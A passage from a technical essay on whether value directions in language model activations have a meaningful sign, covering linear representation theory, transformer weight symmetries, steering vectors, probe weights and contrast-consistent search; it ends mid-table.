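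In practice the match is often better than this worst case. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same data and found that their representations came closer to being equal up to a linear map with more data, larger networks and longer training. Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks had more similar representations, though only on synthetic data. Some of the image classifiers they trained had dissimilar representations even though they performed similarly well. Carrying a direction over from one trained model to another therefore requires evidence. Within a single model, f·u gives the log-odds exactly, so no theorem is needed.

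### Choosing an order for the two values

So far, the difference vector has come from one pair of words. A concept's direction has to come from many pairs whose difference vectors point in about the same direction. Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same, such as the gender of the person a word refers to, and they consider only concepts with two values. They put the values in order, for instance male⇒female, and collect pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman".

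They then define the cone of a vector u as the set of its positive multiples, {αu : α > 0}. A vector u represents the concept if, for every pair, the token vector of the second word minus that of the first lies in the cone of u. If such a vector exists, it is unique except for its length.

Suppose that, for the concept safe⇒harmful, the difference from "safe" to "harmful" is (1, 0) and the difference from "harmless" to "dangerous" is (3, 0). Both differences lie in the cone of (1, 0), so the concept has a direction. If the second difference were (−3, 0), the two would still share an axis, but no cone would contain both, so the concept would not meet the definition. Park and colleagues say they use a cone "because the sign of the difference is significant".

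Adding a vector v to the context vector changes a word pair's log-odds by the inner product of v and the pair's difference vector. If two pairs' difference vectors lie in the same cone, these changes always have the same sign, so no v can make "harmful" more likely relative to "safe" while making "dangerous" less likely relative to "harmless". If they don't share a cone, some v can. For differences of (1, 0) and (1, 2), for example, adding (1, −1) raises the first log-odds by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Without the cone condition, the same vector may therefore point toward harm for one pair of words and away from it for another.

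None of this determines which value should come first. Park and colleagues write that the ordering "makes the sign of a representation meaningful", and that female⇒male has the opposite sign to male⇒female. Swapping the two values reverses every difference, so all the differences then lie in the cone of −u. Whether the pairs agree with each other is therefore a matter of fact, but the order of the values is a convention, like the choice of which electric charge to call positive.

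With the order fixed, Park and colleagues prove that the log-odds of a pair's second word over its first equal αf·u, where α is positive and can differ from pair to pair. (In words, they describe u as giving the probability of "king", but with the order male⇒female the formula gives the log-odds of "queen", and the coefficients for "king" would have the opposite sign.) Zero also has a fixed meaning here, because the two words of every pair are equally likely when f·u = 0, whereas the zero point of a probe is usually a matter of choice.

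They tested the definition on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical but some not, such as male⇒female, small⇒big and French⇒Spanish. For each pair of words, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs for that concept and measured how far the omitted pair's difference pointed along that average. For every concept except thing⇒part, the omitted pairs lined up with the average much better than random pairs of words did. The omitted pair had no influence on the average, so the measurement could have been negative. The result is therefore evidence that the pairs share an orientation as well as an axis.

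None of the 27 concepts is moral or evaluative, so the evidence applies to values only by analogy. One pair also shows how a direction can pick up values unintentionally. For the concept frequent⇒infrequent, Park and colleagues pair "bad" with "terrible" as a common word and a rarer synonym, but "terrible" is also worse than "bad". Averaging over many pairs should dilute such side effects if they don't all run in the same direction. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that it is difficult to isolate a concept using pairs alone, and that the method works only for two-valued concepts whose pairs consist of single tokens. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text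 is about an animal.

### Why training would give every pair the same sign

The definition covers what it would mean for the pairs to agree, but not why they should. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) look for an explanation using a simplified model of language. In this model, a text fixes some two-valued concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, which is then settled by the next token, "king" or "queen".

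Their first result covers concepts whose odds don't depend on other concepts. If, in every context that leaves gender open, the model has learned the same log-odds for gender whatever the other concepts are, then the difference vectors for gender are all parallel, at least in the part of the space those contexts span. This follows almost directly from the softmax, because equal log-odds in all those contexts mean equal products f·u.

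The second result replaces that demanding condition with an argument about how networks learn. If one context implies "female" and another implies "male", with fixed context vectors w₁ and w₀, then "queen" should be far more likely than "king" after the first. Training therefore pushes w₁·u up, where u is g("queen") − g("king"). After the second context, "king" should be more likely, so training pushes w₀·u down. For "woman" and "man", training solves the same problem with the same two context vectors. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps that reduce its error, makes all of these differences line up in the limit, so that the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to 1.

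Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (−1, 0), and the differences for the two pairs start at (−1, 2) and (1, −1). These point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.95. The error depends only on the first coordinate of each difference, so gradient descent increases that coordinate without limit and doesn't change the second. When the differences reach (10, 2) and (10, −1), their cosine is 0.96.

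The limit is 1, never −1, so training aligns the pairs' orientations as well as their axes. This happens because feminine words tend to follow contexts that imply "female", which links the sign on the token side to the sign on the context side. But swapping the names of the concept's two values, or starting training with every vector reversed, would produce a mirror image with the same predictions. The model of Jiang and colleagues includes positive versus negative sentiment as a possible concept, and nothing in it distinguishes the value 1 from the value 0.

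The proof covers a part of the training problem in which the context vectors don't change, so it offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't fully explain a large model. Jiang and colleagues also argue that gradient descent tends to put independent concepts nearly at right angles. If so, training may favour certain angles even though the predictions don't determine them. Marconato and colleagues observe that parallel differences appear more widely in real models than their theorem requires, and suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may be responsible.

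### From a token direction to a steering vector

The vector u compares tokens, while a steering vector v is added to the context vector, so they transform differently. Under the changes that leave predictions the same, u becomes Au and v becomes A⁻ᵀv. Suppose both are (1, 0). After the shear in the table, u is (1, 1) and v is still (1, 0). Their product v·u is still 1, so adding v raises the log-odds by the same amount as before, but u and v are no longer equal.

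Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the same point about probes and steering vectors in general in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers often measure the angle between them or use a probe's weights for steering. Yao and colleagues prove that any rule for converting one into the other that works in all coordinate systems requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

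Fixing the sign requires less. Park and colleagues use pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," to define the steering side of a concept. Adding the difference v between their context vectors should raise the probability of the concept's second value without affecting unrelated concepts. They prove that v·u > 0, where u is the concept's own vector, and that v·u′ = 0 for the vector u′ of any concept that can vary freely alongside the first. Swapping the order of the two values reverses both v and u, so their product stays positive.

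Suitable pairs of contexts are hard to find, so Park and colleagues compute v from u instead, using an inner product. An inner product assigns the number uᵀMu′ to two vectors u and u′, where the matrix M is symmetric and *positive definite* (uᵀMu > 0 for every nonzero u). The ordinary dot product uses M = I. Park and colleagues look for a *causal inner product*, which is zero for the vectors of any two concepts that can each change without the other, such as English⇒French and male⇒female ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations). They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept carries no information about the other. This assumption leaves a family of possible matrices. They choose the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors, but note that they have no principle for singling out one member of the family.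 The steering vector is then v = Mu.

Suppose the covariance matrix is [2 1; 1 1], whose inverse is M = [1 −1; −1 2]. Let u = (1, 0) for safe⇒harmful and u′ = (1, 1) for casual⇒formal. The ordinary angle between u and u′ is 45°, but uᵀMu′ = 0. The table compares adding u to the context vector (2, 1) with adding v = Mu = (1, −1).

| | Context vector | Log-odds, "harmful" over "safe" | Log-odds, "formal" over "casual" |
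|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| After adding u | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| After adding v | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |

Adding u makes the output more formal as a side effect, while adding v does not. The vector v is tilted 45° away from u. A different M could tilt it further, but always by less than 90°, because v·u = uᵀMu is positive by definition. A steering vector computed this way therefore always pushes towards the pole that u points to. If the researcher starts from −u, the result is −v. The inner product preserves the sign of the starting vector but can't determine what that sign should be.

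For two different concepts, the choice of inner product can change the sign of the result. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 2) have an ordinary dot product of 1, but their inner product under the matrix above is −1. If they stood for harmfulness and rudeness, the two concepts would point broadly the same way under the first measure and broadly opposite ways under the second. Anyone claiming that two value directions are "aligned" therefore needs to say which inner product they used and why.

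In LLaMA-2, the method worked as intended on the examples that Park and colleagues report. "King" was the most likely next word after "Long live the". When they added increasing multiples of the male⇒female steering vector, "queen" became the most likely word, and at the largest multiple "king" dropped out of the top five. The log-odds of "King" over "king", which differ in capitalisation but not gender, barely changed.

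It is less clear that the causal inner product reveals how the model organises concepts. Park and colleagues found that most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under it, and took this as support for the theory. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-2 7B's hidden states, typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. Using the inverse covariance also amounts to whitening the token vectors, which Lee and colleagues note can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, reports that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason for it. So near-orthogonality is weak evidence that a concept has a direction of its own.

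v·u is positive for every nonzero u, including the difference between two unrelated words, so its sign can't show that the model represents a concept. Better evidence is that pairs left out of the average still point the same way.

### What this settles, and for which layer

Of the four senses of orientation distinguished at the start, the softmax most clearly fixes the effect on the output. If adding v to the context vector makes "harmful" more likely relative to "safe", it does so in every equivalent description of the model, provided that v is transformed along with everything else. The softmax does not fix the signs of the coordinates, since A = −I reverses them all. It also does not fix the name of the positive pole, which comes from the order in which somebody listed the two values.

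The remaining sense of orientation is whether unlabelled data look different at the two ends of the direction. For a given pair of words, each text has the same score f·u in all equivalent models, so the distribution of scores, including any lopsidedness, is the same too. As before, the distribution depends on which texts one collects.

Words are therefore a better reference for a direction's sign than skewness, but a direction that makes the word "harmful" more likely does not necessarily make the output more harmful. A model that refuses a request may well use the word to explain why.

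All of these results concern the final-layer vector, which goes straight into the softmax. Lee and colleagues stress that the theorems of Park and Jiang cover only this layer and do not justify claims about earlier ones. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), a more recent paper on nearly equal predictions, considers only the final representations because the existing theory applies to those. At an earlier layer, a push has to pass through the rest of the network before it affects any token, so it may change the log-odds by different amounts in different texts. This matters for research on values because Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity work better in the middle layers than towards the end.

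## Which sign changes leave a transformer's behaviour unchanged

Before the last layer, the *network symmetries* determine which signs are conventions. These symmetries are changes to a network's weights that leave its outputs the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu survey them in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) and note that a network inherits the symmetries of its parts. We can therefore examine a transformer one component at a time.

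### Single units

A unit in a simple network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a bias, applies an activation function to z, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. If the activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, then tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of the incoming weights and the bias flips the sign of the unit's output. Flipping the signs of the outgoing weights as well cancels the change. With z = 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, the unit contributes 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 before the flips and (−2) × (−0.76) = 1.52 after them.

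Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, none of them redundant, has no symmetries except sign flips and reorderings of its units. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended this to any number of layers, under conditions such as no weight being zero. They let the input t take complex values and found the points where a unit's output becomes infinite. For a first-layer unit that computes tanh((wt + θ)/2), these points are ((2m + 1)πi − θ)/w, for every integer m. Reversing the signs of both w and θ gives the same set of points, so the points determine the weight and bias except for a sign flip applied to both.

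Many networks instead use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit outputs 2 when z is 2. If we reverse the signs of its incoming weights, it outputs 0, and no outgoing weight can recover the 2. According to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021), the well-known symmetries of these networks are reordering units and multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) cites a proof by Phuong and Lampert that every architecture includes some ReLU networks with no other symmetries, but also shows that a sizeable set of networks has extra ones. For example, ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so we could reverse a unit's incoming weights if other units could supply the missing z.

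GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is about 0.84 at 1 and −0.16 at −1, so flipping a GELU unit also changes the function. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that even rescaling a GELU unit by a positive factor changes the function. ReLU and GELU units generally have an intrinsic orientation because they respond strongly to positive inputs and weakly or not at all to negative ones. Most sparse autoencoder latents are one-sided in a similar way.

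Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use SwiGLU units, which multiply two numbers. One comes from the *gate*, which applies a one-sided curve called Swish, and the other from the *up projection*, a plain weighted sum. The *down projection* then carries the product back to the residual stream. If the gate gives 0.5, the up projection gives 6 and the down weight is 2, the unit contributes 0.5 × 6 × 2 = 6. Sweeney shows that reversing the signs of the up and down weights together leaves the contribution unchanged, since 0.5 × (−6) × (−2) is also 6. Reversing the gate's weights would change the result even if the down weights were reversed too, because Swish(−z) is not −Swish(z).

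This affects how to read claims about individual neurons. If a GELU unit takes large positive values on insults, the positive sign reflects something about the network. For a SwiGLU unit, the sign is meaningful only together with the sign of the unit's outgoing weights, although whether insults open the unit's gate doesn't depend on a convention.

### Attention heads

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a *query* vector from one token, and a *key* vector and a *value* vector from another. The dot product of the query and key helps determine how much of the value the first token receives, and an output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. Reversing the sign of every query and every key has no effect, because (−q)·(−k) = q·k.

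*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, in the basic form of attention, a head's behaviour depends only on the product of its query and key matrices and the product of its value and output matrices. Any invertible change to one matrix in a pair therefore leaves the head's behaviour unchanged if the other matrix undergoes the inverse change. One example is flipping the sign of the same coordinate in both matrices.

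Most recent models add rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this leaves far fewer symmetries between queries and keys. Each pair can still be rotated and rescaled, which includes reversing the signs of both coordinates, since that is a half-turn. Reversing only one sign is not allowed, because it is a reflection and would make the positional rotation run backwards. The value and output matrices keep all their symmetries, since rotary encoding isn't applied between them.

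Mistaking a convention for a fact about the model can lead engineers to damage the model. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied the query weights of attention heads by positive numbers and divided the key weights by the same numbers. This leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the gradients with respect to those weights, which engineers sometimes use to decide which heads to remove. In the largest of 14 such tests, the rankings from two versions of one sentiment classifier differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 50.9% and the other 94.8%. Gradients with respect to the input stayed the same, because they depend only on the function the model computes.

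### The residual stream

Value directions usually lie in the residual stream, so its symmetries matter most. To flip one coordinate of the stream, we reverse the sign of that coordinate in the token embeddings and in everything that later layers write to it, and we reverse the sign of the weights that read it. If a query weight of 4 multiplies a coordinate of 3, it contributes 12, and after the flip −4 multiplies −3 and still contributes 12. The queries, keys, values and hidden units therefore do not change.

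The obstacle is normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before it enters a layer. RMSNorm divides the hidden state by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate), then multiplies each coordinate by a learned *gain*. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. The table shows the effect of flipping the signs of coordinates in the hidden state (2, 3, 1), with every gain set to 1.

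| | Hidden state | LayerNorm, after subtracting the average | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0.93, 1.39, 0.46) |
| Second coordinate flipped | (2, −3, 1) | (2, −3, 1) | (0.93, −1.39, 0.46) |
| All coordinates flipped | (−2, −3, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (−0.93, −1.39, −0.46) |

RMSNorm divides by a number computed from the squares of the coordinates, which don't depend on signs, so every flip passes through unchanged. LayerNorm also subtracts the average. Flipping the second coordinate of (2, 3, 1) changes the average from 2 to 0, which affects every coordinate. The output is now a multiple of (2, −3, 1), but for the flip to pass through unchanged it would have to be a multiple of (0, −1, −1), the original output with its second coordinate flipped. Flipping all the coordinates also reverses the sign of the average, so the output is the negative of the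 original.

Sweeney's theorem states that one can reorder the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream and flip their signs without changing its outputs. With LayerNorm, all the signs must flip together, while with RMSNorm each can flip separately. An RMSNorm model with 4,096 coordinates therefore has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ equivalent sign patterns.

Elhage and colleagues allowed any rotation of the residual stream, but they analysed simplified transformers. In a real RMSNorm model, each coordinate has its own gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates with different gains. Sweeney checked five public models and found no two coordinates whose gains agreed at every layer, so only reorderings and sign flips remain. Multiplying the gains into the neighbouring weights first makes all rotations available again. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) finds a similar continuous freedom for LayerNorm,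 but only for rotations that leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged, because LayerNorm subtracts the average and so removes the part of the hidden state along that vector.

Sweeney also tested the theorem numerically. In seven models, including Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, random reorderings changed the output scores by at most 0.00013, which is within rounding error. For the models with RMSNorm or a similar normalisation, these tests combined the reorderings with separate flips. Separate flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed a score by as much as 105.8.

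Signs are also more purely conventional than scales, because flipping them doesn't affect further training. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim rescaled paired matrices in a small language model without noticeably changing its predictions, then resumed training. The rescaled model ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) about 3.8 higher than the original's, because enlarging a weight shrinks its gradient and standard optimisers don't make correspondingly larger updates. A sign flip reverses both a weight and its gradient without changing their sizes. Sweeney shows algebraically that AdamW, a standard optimiser, then makes the same update with the sign reversed, so two models that differ only by reorderings and flips should remain equivalent throughout training.

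### What happens to a steering vector

Relabelling a model means reordering its coordinates and flipping signs. A steering vector keeps its effect in the relabelled model only if it is reordered and flipped in the same way. Sweeney tested this on TinyLlama-1.1B with steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. Sweeney measured each vector's effect as the change in the model's preference for one kind of continuation over its opposite. After a random relabelling, the transformed vectors had almost exactly their original effects, with a mean error below 0.00003 for each behaviour.

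Sweeney then compared the ten largest coordinates of each vector before and after. On average, the two lists shared 0.05 coordinates for sentiment and none for the other two behaviours. Two random sets of ten from TinyLlama's 2,048 coordinates would also share about 0.05. The vector's effect therefore stayed the same even though the two lists overlapped no more than chance would predict.

If we reorder the vector's coordinates but leave out the sign flips, about half of them have the wrong sign. Their contributions tend to cancel those of the correct half, so the vector is roughly at right angles to the one we wanted. Sweeney measured the damage using adapters, small sets of additional weights that here taught a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the adapters' accuracy in the original model and after moving them to a relabelled copy.

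| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabelled model without adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter reordered and flipped | 0.944 | 0.950 |

In the Qwen model, an adapter with the right order and the wrong signs was no better than no adapter (0.945 and 0.944 differ by a single review). Sweeney knew each relabelling exactly, so the success of the bottom row follows from the algebra. The experiment confirms that the rules work in real software and shows how much of its benefit an adapter can lose if someone ignores the signs.

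### Can a symmetry swap harmful and harmless texts?

If every sign in the residual stream is arbitrary, it may seem that the two ends of a harmfulness direction must be arbitrary too. The following argument shows why that doesn't follow:

1. A symmetry of the residual stream reorders and flips the coordinates of every text's hidden state, and changes the weights that read and write those coordinates to match.
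2. A direction computed from the hidden states, such as the harmful average minus the harmless average, undergoes the same reordering and flips.
3. The dot product of a text's hidden state with the direction therefore stays the same.
4. So every text keeps its place along the direction, and no such symmetry swaps the harmful texts with the harmless ones.

The third step holds because a dot product adds up products of matching coordinates, and in each product either both numbers change sign or neither does. Suppose the harmful average is (3, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 1), so the direction is (2, 1). The harmful average scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 and the harmless one scores 3. If we flip the sign of the first coordinate, the averages become (−3, 2) and (−1, 1) and the direction becomes (−2, 1), but the scores are still 8 and 3.

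The direction moves along with the texts because it is calculated from them. A researcher who had never heard of the symmetry would get (−2, 1) by subtracting the averages in the relabelled model, so the second premise does not assume the conclusion. If we left the direction at (2, 1), the scores would be −4 and −1, and the harmful average would become the lower one. Sweeney accordingly treats relabelling as affecting claims that name particular coordinates, but not claims about directions within a single model.

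Venkatesh and Kurapath consider multiplying the hidden states at one layer by any invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights by its inverse. If the steering vector v also becomes Av, steering has exactly the same effect on the next layer. However, dot products between hidden states and the steering vector can change if A stretches some coordinates more than others.

For example, if the difference between the averages is (1, 1), texts at (3, 0) and (0, 2) score 3 and 2. Doubling the second coordinate changes the difference to (1, 2) and moves the second text to (0, 4). The scores are then 3 and 8, so the second text now scores higher. The order of the two averages can't reverse, because the gap between their scores is the squared length of the difference vector, which is always positive. A linear probe's scores also stay the same if its weights undergo the inverse change. A probe with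 weights (1, 1) becomes one with weights (1, 0.5), and the texts still score 3 and 2.

In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model as it is normally stored, reordering coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't rescale them, so the ordinary dot product stays the same. Inside an attention head or among SwiGLU units, rescaling can also leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the argument holds for probe scores but not for projections onto a difference-in-means vector.

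Sweeney's theorem is also limited to changes of coordinates with matching changes to the weights, so it does not cover every change that preserves the outputs. If nothing later in the network responds to a direction, as with the unused third coordinate of the context vectors, rearranging the texts along it would not affect any prediction. The argument is therefore strongest for directions that the model uses.

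### Carrying a direction to another model

The argument compares a model with relabelled versions of itself. For two independently trained models, Sweeney proves that outputs alone can't provide a canonical map between their coordinates. If model B′ is a copy of model B with the sign of coordinate 17 flipped, the two have identical outputs, so any rule that uses only outputs must give the same map from model A to both. But a vector carried from A needs opposite signs at coordinate 17 in B and B′, so the map must be wrong for at least one of them.

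"Towards harm" can still mean the same thing in two models, because the proof concerns coordinates and excludes any information from hidden states. Suppose we run the same labelled texts through A, B and B′, and in each model subtract the average hidden state for harmless texts from the average for harmful ones. The labels supply information that the outputs lack, so the resulting direction runs from harmless to harmful in all three models, although its sign at coordinate 17 is opposite in B and B′. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a related result about probes, that a shared family of linear concepts determines a canonical space for transferring them between models.

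Copying a vector directly is much easier if both models descend from the same base model. Sweeney ran the same texts through pairs of such models and matched the coordinates whose values were most strongly correlated, positively or negatively. Between 96% and 100% of coordinates matched the same coordinate in the other model. A sentiment vector from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, copied unchanged into a version trained further on mathematics, had about 69% of the effect of the mathematical model's own vector. In the other direction the figure was 65%. Fine-tuning evidently tends to leave the coordinates where they were, although this is not mathematically guaranteed.

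Models from separate training runs have much less in common. Sweeney compared Qwen2-0.5B with Qwen2.5-0.5B and kept only the coordinates whose partner and sign stayed the same across encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Of 896 coordinates, 28 passed, and ten of these had a negative sign.

To check whether the negative signs were real, Sweeney pushed a coordinate in one model and its partner in the other, and measured how well the resulting changes in next-token scores correlated. Pushing each coordinate by two standard deviations gave an average correlation of 0.132 across the ten pairs when the partner moved in the opposite direction, as its fitted sign required, and −0.112 when it moved in the same direction. At eight standard deviations, the figures were 0.185 and −0.010. The fitted sign did better for all ten pairs at every strength, so these coordinates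 do seem to be reversed. The correlations are still low, and a larger pair of Qwen models shared only 15 of 1,536 coordinates. (If opposite pushes had exactly opposite effects, each pair of correlations would be equal and opposite. They nearly are for the smaller pushes but not for the larger ones.)

Without the stability test, the matching would have suggested far more reversals than the evidence supports. The procedure pairs every coordinate with one in the other model, even if the two models have nothing in common. The correlation between unrelated coordinates is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample and is equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of their fitted signs will be negative by chance. When Sweeney shuffled the tokens so that the two models' hidden states no longer corresponded, 49.7% of the signs were negative. A model with randomly flipped coordinates would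 also give about 50%, so that figure can't distinguish real reversals from noise.

More text can help tell them apart. When Sweeney matched the base and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 47.3% of the signs were negative using 39 tokens, compared with 4.8% using 36,010 tokens. Sweeney also checked 29 coordinates that had negative signs on one set of texts, and none kept the same partner and sign across all four sets tried.

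Two models can have directions in common even when their individual coordinates don't match. For Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best reordering with sign flips predicted new hidden states worse than guessing their average. A general linear map, which can combine many coordinates of one model to predict each coordinate of the other, explained about 47% of the variance. A harmfulness direction spread over many coordinates might therefore carry over through such a map even if hardly any single coordinate does. Since the map is only approximate, it would still be worth running labelled texts through the second model to check that the direction hasn't been reversed.

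## How labels set the sign of a probe, and what happens without them

A supervised probe gets its sign from its labels, which is why labelled texts can expose a reversed direction. Suppose a researcher labels harmful texts 1 and harmless texts 0, then trains a linear probe to give harmful texts higher scores. If the researcher swaps the labels and retrains the probe, every weight changes sign, and a high score now indicates a harmless text. The language model hasn't changed, so the probe's overall sign is a convention. But it is an empirical question whether the probe agrees with other directions computed from the same labels, and whether its scores keep their meaning on new texts.

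### Weights and differences in means

Let d be the harmful average minus the harmless average, and let S be the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. For two bell-shaped classes with the same S, like the clouds that Radojičić and colleagues study, the best linear probe has the weights

w = S⁻¹d.

Swapping the labels reverses d but does not change S, so w reverses too. The average harmful text scores higher than the average harmless one by w·d = dᵀS⁻¹d, which is positive for any nonzero d, for the same reason that Park and colleagues' steering vectors always push towards the pole they start from. The angle between the best probe and the difference-in-means vector can therefore be large, but it is always less than 90°.

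Most probes are trained with logistic regression, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training texts. These weights needn't equal S⁻¹d, but w·d is still positive on the training texts if the probe fits them better than a constant guess would. The error is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, and at w = 0, where the probe makes a constant guess, it slopes down most steeply along d. Any weights with a lower error must therefore lie on the downhill side, where w·d is positive.

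An individual weight can have the opposite sign from the class difference on its coordinate. Suppose d = (1, 0.5), each coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. Then S = [1 0.8; 0.8 1], and w is about (1.67, −0.83). The second weight is negative even though harmful texts have higher values on both coordinates. Much of the variation in the first coordinate is unrelated to harm, and the second coordinate shares most of it. Subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels this shared variation, which helps more than the coordinate's own small difference between the classes. Harmful texts still score higher on average, since w·d = 1.67 − 0.42 = 1.25.

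With these weights, a random harmful text outscores a random harmless one about 79% of the time. If we used d itself as the weights, the figure would be 73%. This percentage, written as a number between 0 and 1, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5, and reversing a probe changes its AUROC from a to 1 − a.

The weight of −0.83 therefore doesn't mean that harmful texts have lower values on the second coordinate. In a 2014 paper on brain imaging, Haufe and colleagues recommended multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data before interpreting them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that for the best probe, this product is d multiplied by 1 + π(1 − π)w·d, where π is the share of harmful texts. The multiplier is always positive. In the example with equal classes, it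 is about 1.31 and the product is (1.31, 0.66), so both signs again match the differences in means.

This problem is separate from the arbitrary coordinate signs of a transformer. If we flip the sign of the model's second coordinate, d becomes (1, −0.5) and w becomes (1.67, 0.83), so their second entries still have opposite signs. Other changes of coordinates can remove the disagreement. For example, w and d are equal in coordinates where S is the identity matrix.

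### Detecting a concept and changing it

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain the gap between w and d geometrically. A probe needs the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the classes, while a steering vector needs the direction that leads from one member of a contrast pair to the other. These directions are the same if the model represents every other feature perpendicular to the concept. If another feature is not perpendicular to the concept, the boundary tilts but the line between the members of a pair does not.

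Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness, and 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, for sentiment. S had no inverse because there were fewer texts than coordinates, so they used directions proportional to (S + λI)⁻¹d. A small λ takes the covariance fully into account and gives a probe-like direction. As λ grows, the direction turns towards d.

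They tested each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector. Because a stronger push changes behaviour more, they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best with λ near the average within-class variance, giving an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for d. The best steering direction was closer to d than the best probe was. This held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and also when they used the same texts for probing and steering.

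At the probe end, the direction had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with d, or an angle of about 63° to 76°. For truthfulness, adding the probe-like direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as adding d. For sentiment, the shift was 76% to 100% as large. Sadeghi and Becker could predict which directions would steer best by assuming that only the added vector's component along d affects behaviour, although for sentiment the rest of the vector sometimes helped too.

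The cosines had to be positive because S + λI is positive definite, so only their size is informative. The steering results are better evidence about orientation. The probe and d lie on clearly different axes in these models, but steering along either one moved the output in the same direction in all six cases, which the algebra does not guarantee.

The orientation also carried over from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models using neutral text, without concept labels. Steering vectors are transferred with the forward map and probes with the transpose of the reverse map, because the two transform differently. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, and the transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own. None of the twelve combinations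 of source, target and concept gave a negative figure, as a reversed direction would have. The combinations all involve the same three models, so they aren't independent, but a map fitted without concept labels can evidently preserve the sign that labels set in the first model.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels aren't always available or reliable, especially for questions that people can't answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels. They turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". From each text's hidden state, they subtract the average for texts with the same ending, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a probe that turns each hidden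 state into a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the text is true.

If p⁺ is the output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the output for the "No" text, the loss for that question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second term penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses a corrected second term, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The table gives the loss for several pairs of outputs.

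| p⁺ and p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss | Corrected loss |
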